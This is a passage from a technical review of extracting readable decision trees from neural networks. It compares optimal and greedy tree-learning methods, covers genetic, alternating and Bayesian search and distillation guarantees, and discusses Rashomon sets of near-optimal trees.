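| Skin colours | 196,045 | 3 | 218 | 10 | 211 |

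ConTree finished the depth-4 search on 12 of the 16 datasets. Much of the running time usually goes into proving that a tree is optimal rather than finding a good one. For the pulsar data, ConTree needed only 191 seconds to find a depth-4 tree whose training accuracy was provably within one percentage point of the best.

These times suggest that an exact search could replace find-node in Schetinin and colleagues' method. A depth-3 tree has room for seven tests, and the average extracted tree in the 40-newborn experiment had five. Searching only the inputs the network selected would also be much faster. The result would be the best tree of that depth on the cleaned data, but it would still be less accurate if the network had dropped a useful input or cleaning had removed examples of real artifacts.

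Newer programs give up some certainty of finding the best tree so that they can search for deeper ones. SPLIT, by Babbar and colleagues, first finds the best tests near the root on the assumption that greedy splits follow, then replaces the greedy branches with optimal ones. The resulting tree is not proven to be optimal. For depth-5 trees that predict bicycle rentals, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about 10, and a faster variant of SPLIT about one. SPLIT and GOSDT had similar errors on new data because the lower tests in nearly optimal trees are usually also the greedy choices, so exhaustive search matters most near the root.

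Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026), in *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features*, present a version of the search that finds a good tree early and still finds the best one eventually. ConTree fully optimizes the left branch of each split before it looks at the right one, so an interrupted search can return a lopsided tree that is worse than C4.5's. Their version first follows the greedy ranking of tests, then allows one departure from it, then more. On medium-sized datasets at depths 4 and 5, it produced better trees than ConTree within limited time.

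Two papers from September 2026 also try to extend the range of these methods. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* uses approximate solutions for deeper trees. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* reduces the number of features and examples, as Schetinin and colleagues do before growing their trees.

### How much greedy trees lose

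A better search can help a lot on a problem designed to be difficult. On Monk 2, a standard artificial dataset, CART grew a tree with 16 leaves, while GOSDT found one with 9, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021).

*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest controlled comparison, on 109 real datasets with two classes and up to 100,000 examples. CART and the optimal program chose from the same yes-no features, with ten thresholds per numerical feature. Cross-validation set the number of tests in the optimal trees and the size penalty in CART. With the same depth limit, the optimal trees were more accurate on new cases by an average of 1.3 percentage points at depth 3, 1.6 at depth 4 and 1.7 at depth 5.

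Without a depth limit, CART was very slightly more accurate than the optimal depth-5 trees, but its trees were five times larger. Earlier studies disagreed about whether optimal trees predict better because some limited the depth of the greedy trees and others did not. The main benefit of an optimal search is therefore a smaller tree for the same accuracy, and people who extract a tree to read it need a small one.

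Brita and colleagues report a larger gap, about 5 percent at depth 3, perhaps partly because some of their datasets have many classes. One has 12, while a depth-3 tree has only eight leaves, so a wasted test does more damage. Gaps also vary widely across datasets, and Babbar and colleagues cite earlier results in which some reached 10 points.

More data did not close the gap between greedy and optimal trees. Van der Linden and colleagues generated examples from random trees of depth 3. With more than 1,000 examples, the optimal program classified all new cases correctly using eight leaves, the same number as the true tree. CART also reached 100 percent, but with 11 leaves. When they limited CART to depth 3, its accuracy stopped rising at about 98 percent, because it kept making the same greedy choices with additional examples. An extraction program that sends the network more queries but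 still splits greedily would probably get the same result.

Dietterich warned in 1995 that optimal trees would overfit, because a thorough search finds more coincidental patterns in the training data. The comparison supports this only for optimal trees whose size was not tuned, which did worse than depth-limited greedy trees when data were scarce. After tuning, the optimal trees were more accurate than CART trees even when many labels were wrong.

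When the true boundary was slanted, as a network's often is, CART without a depth limit predicted better than the optimal trees, though it used many more nodes. Under the same depth limit, the optimal trees still predicted better.

### Using the network's answers as labels

All these experiments measured accuracy on the datasets' own labels, not fidelity to a network. Replacing those labels with the network's predictions would make the same programs maximise fidelity. Shikuri and Fujisawa argue that exact algorithms make trees more useful as stand-ins for opaque models. Their own exact method searches for the best match to a model's predictions, but it divides a map into regions instead of growing a tree. The exact search was too slow for large datasets, so they first group nearby points and prove a limit on the resulting error.

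An opaque model can also guide the search for a tree that isn't meant to describe that model. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) trains many small trees that vote together and uses them to make guesses that speed up GOSDT. The final tree still learns from the true labels. On two datasets, the guided search took less time than a commercial program for optimal trees to reach the same accuracy.

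An exact search can use many queries for extraction because its running time grows only roughly in proportion to the number of examples. Van der Linden and colleagues found optimal depth-4 trees for 100,000 artificial examples with 100 yes-no features in seconds.

One can also calculate how well a result on sampled queries carries over to other inputs. With 100 yes-no features, there are at most $M = 100^7 \times 2^8$ depth-3 trees with two classes. Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every tree's fidelity on $N$ random queries differs from its true fidelity by at most

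$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2N}}$$

For $N = 100{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 1.4 percentage points. The tree with the highest fidelity on the sample is therefore within 2.9 points of the best depth-3 tree overall. This holds only if the queries come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. TREPAN's telephone-fault experiment showed how poor the results can be when the two distributions differ.

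### Evolving, adjusting and sampling trees

Some methods search over whole trees without proving anything about the result, which lets them handle larger trees and other kinds of tests. G-REX, which Johansson, König and Niklasson developed in the early 2000s, extracts rules using genetic programming. It starts with a population of random trees or rules and scores each one by its agreement with the network minus a penalty for length, much like $R(T)$. It then creates the next generation from the higher-scoring ones by swapping branches between pairs of trees and occasionally changing a test at random.

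Exchanging branches can replace half a tree in one step, which greedy induction never does. If one tree starts with $x_1$ and another contains a test on $x_2$, an exchange can assemble part of the XOR tree even though neither test was useful by itself. However, the program cannot determine whether a better tree exists, and two runs on the same network may return different trees.

Tree alternating optimisation, which Hada and colleagues used to imitate the last layers of an image network, starts from a complete tree and improves one test at a time. To improve a test, it keeps the rest of the tree fixed and sends each example that reaches the test down both branches. If both branches give the right answer, or both give the wrong one, the example doesn't affect the choice of test. Each remaining example has one correct branch, so choosing the new test becomes an ordinary two-class problem. The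 method repeats this throughout the tree until the error stops falling.

The error never rises, but the search can still get stuck at a local optimum. Suppose it starts from the depth-2 greedy tree for XOR, with the decoy $x_3$ at the root. Both leaves under $x_3 = 0$ predict 0, and both under $x_3 = 1$ predict 1. Changing a lower test has no effect because both of its leaves predict the same class. At the root, $x_3$ sends 12 of the 16 cases to the correct side, while $x_1$ or $x_2$ would send only eight. No single change improves the tree, so its accuracy stays at 75 percent.

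In 2021, Zharmagambetov and colleagues found alternating optimisation more accurate than both greedy and optimal methods. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that the study allowed alternating optimisation to use trees up to 30 levels deep, while the GOSDT trees averaged no more than 3.4 leaves on any dataset. The result shows that being able to optimise large trees is useful, but it does not show that the method finds better small ones.

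Bayesian methods don't look for a single best tree. They give each tree a probability given the data,

$$p(T \mid D) \propto p(D \mid T)\,p(T)$$

where $p(D \mid T)$ measures how well the tree explains the labels and the prior $p(T)$ usually favours small trees. A sampler then makes random changes, such as adding a split, removing one or moving a threshold. It always accepts a change that makes the tree more probable. If the new tree is only a tenth as probable, it accepts the change one time in ten, provided that it would propose the reverse change equally often. Over a long enough run, it visits each tree in proportion to its probability.

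Accepting worse trees lets the sampler escape a local solution in principle, but not always in practice. In the decoy example, removing the test on $x_3$ raises the entropy by 0.189 bits per case. Ignoring the prior, this multiplies the tree's probability by about $2^{-0.189N}$ for $N$ cases. The sampler would accept the removal about one time in eight with 16 cases, but practically never with 1,600. It could instead add tests on $x_1$ and $x_2$ below the decoy, but this would produce the unnecessarily large tree with eight leaves.

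Schetinin and colleagues later turned to this approach. Their 2005 paper on Bayesian decision trees with a "sweeping strategy" warns that the sampler can become stuck at a tree far from the most probable ones, and proposes a way to reduce this problem. Averaging the predictions of many sampled trees gives a doctor a measure of confidence, but hundreds of trees can't be read as one explanation. In a 2007 paper, Schetinin and colleagues therefore select from the sample a single tree that is accurate and gives confident answers.

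An exact search can also optimize a Bayesian score. Van der Linden and colleagues compared optimal trees with CART on 109 datasets, measuring average accuracy over a range of tree sizes. The optimal trees were significantly more accurate than CART under every score they tried except the Bayesian one.

### Recovering a tree from the hidden layers

A guarantee can also come from assumptions about what the network has learned. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) summarises and extends a theory of this kind that Boix-Adserà proposed in 2024. Distillation means transferring what a large model has learned to a smaller one, in this case a tree. The distillation algorithm receives random inputs and the network, including its hidden activations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must return a tree that disagrees with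 the network on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs.

The theory assumes that the network computes the same function as some tree, and that its hidden layers encode the steps of that tree linearly. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the list of hidden activations for input $x$. For every partial path from the root, such as "$x_1$ is true and $x_2$ is false", there must be weights $w$ of limited size such that

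$$w \cdot \varphi(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ satisfies the path} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

for every input. The algorithm can then build up paths one condition at a time, keep those that a weighted sum of the activations can reproduce, and assemble a tree from them.

Under this assumption, the running time is polynomial in $d$ and $2^r$, where $d$ is the number of yes-no inputs and $r$ is the depth of the tree. No one yet knows whether any method can learn such trees from examples alone in less than about $d^{O(r)}$ time. For 100 inputs and depth 6, $2^r$ is 64 and $d^r$ is $10^{12}$. These are only the leading terms, but they show how much the hidden layers could help.

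A network can be perfectly accurate and still violate the assumption. For two yes-no inputs, the hidden units $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ are enough to compute XOR, because their sum is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 otherwise. But both units are 0 whenever the inputs are equal, so no weighted sum of them can distinguish two 0s from two 1s, which the first step of a tree that starts with $x_1$ must do. If $\varphi$ also includes the inputs and a constant, weighted sums can represent every step. For example, "$x_1$ and $x_2$" equals $x_1 - h_1$.

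The choice of layers therefore matters, and so does the assumption that a tree computes the network's function. Most networks with numerical inputs have no small equivalent tree with axis-parallel tests. The theorem also guarantees a small error but not the smallest tree, so it is consistent with the proof that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard.

Le and Weber extend the guarantee to problems on graphs, such as whether a short route connects two points. They consider a graph neural network that repeats a small decision tree at every point, passing information between neighbours each time. They prove that some simple tasks of this kind have no ordinary decision tree of polynomial size, so a single tree is the wrong form of explanation for them.

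The running time of Le and Weber's method contains the factor $2^{nrl}$ for $n$ points, $l$ repetitions and an inner tree of depth $r$. With ten points, depth 3 and two repetitions, this factor is $2^{60}$, or more than $10^{18}$. Le and Weber acknowledge that the method is efficient only for a fixed number of points, few repetitions and shallow trees, and they do not claim that it works at a practical scale. In their experiments, they mainly test whether a trained network satisfies the linear assumption.

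### Many trees that are almost equally good

Even a tree that is provably optimal may have many close competitors. The set of all trees whose score is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the best is called the Rashomon set:

$$\{\,T : R(T) \leq R(T^*) + \epsilon\,\}$$

where $T^*$ is an optimal tree. Babbar and colleagues searched for such trees with a maximum depth of 5, a penalty of 0.02 per leaf and a margin of 0.01. Among trees with the same number of leaves, that margin allows one percentage point of extra error. They confirmed at least 27 trees in the set for predicting whether defendants reoffend, 528 for assessing home-equity loans, and 850 for recognising spam.

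Some of these trees may differ only in the order of their tests, like the two XOR trees, one of which starts with $x_1$ and the other with $x_2$. Others may use different features and give different answers. Two trees that each agree with a network on 95 percent of inputs can disagree with each other on up to 10 percent. A reader who sees only one tree could easily mistake an arbitrary choice between similar features for a fact about the network.

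One response is to measure each feature's importance across the whole set instead of in one tree. This used to be slow because the program had to list the set for many resampled versions of the data. For the bicycle data, Babbar and colleagues cut the time from about four hours to just over three minutes, with almost identical importance values. *ArborEnum* (2026) extends the search for such sets to numerical features.

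In extraction, the network can also label inputs on which the competing trees disagree. For example, if one tree tests subdelta power at electrode C3 and another tests it at C4, the network's labels for segments with high power at only one of these electrodes would show which tree matches the network better. Such segments may be rare in real recordings, and creating them artificially brings back the problem of unrealistic queries.
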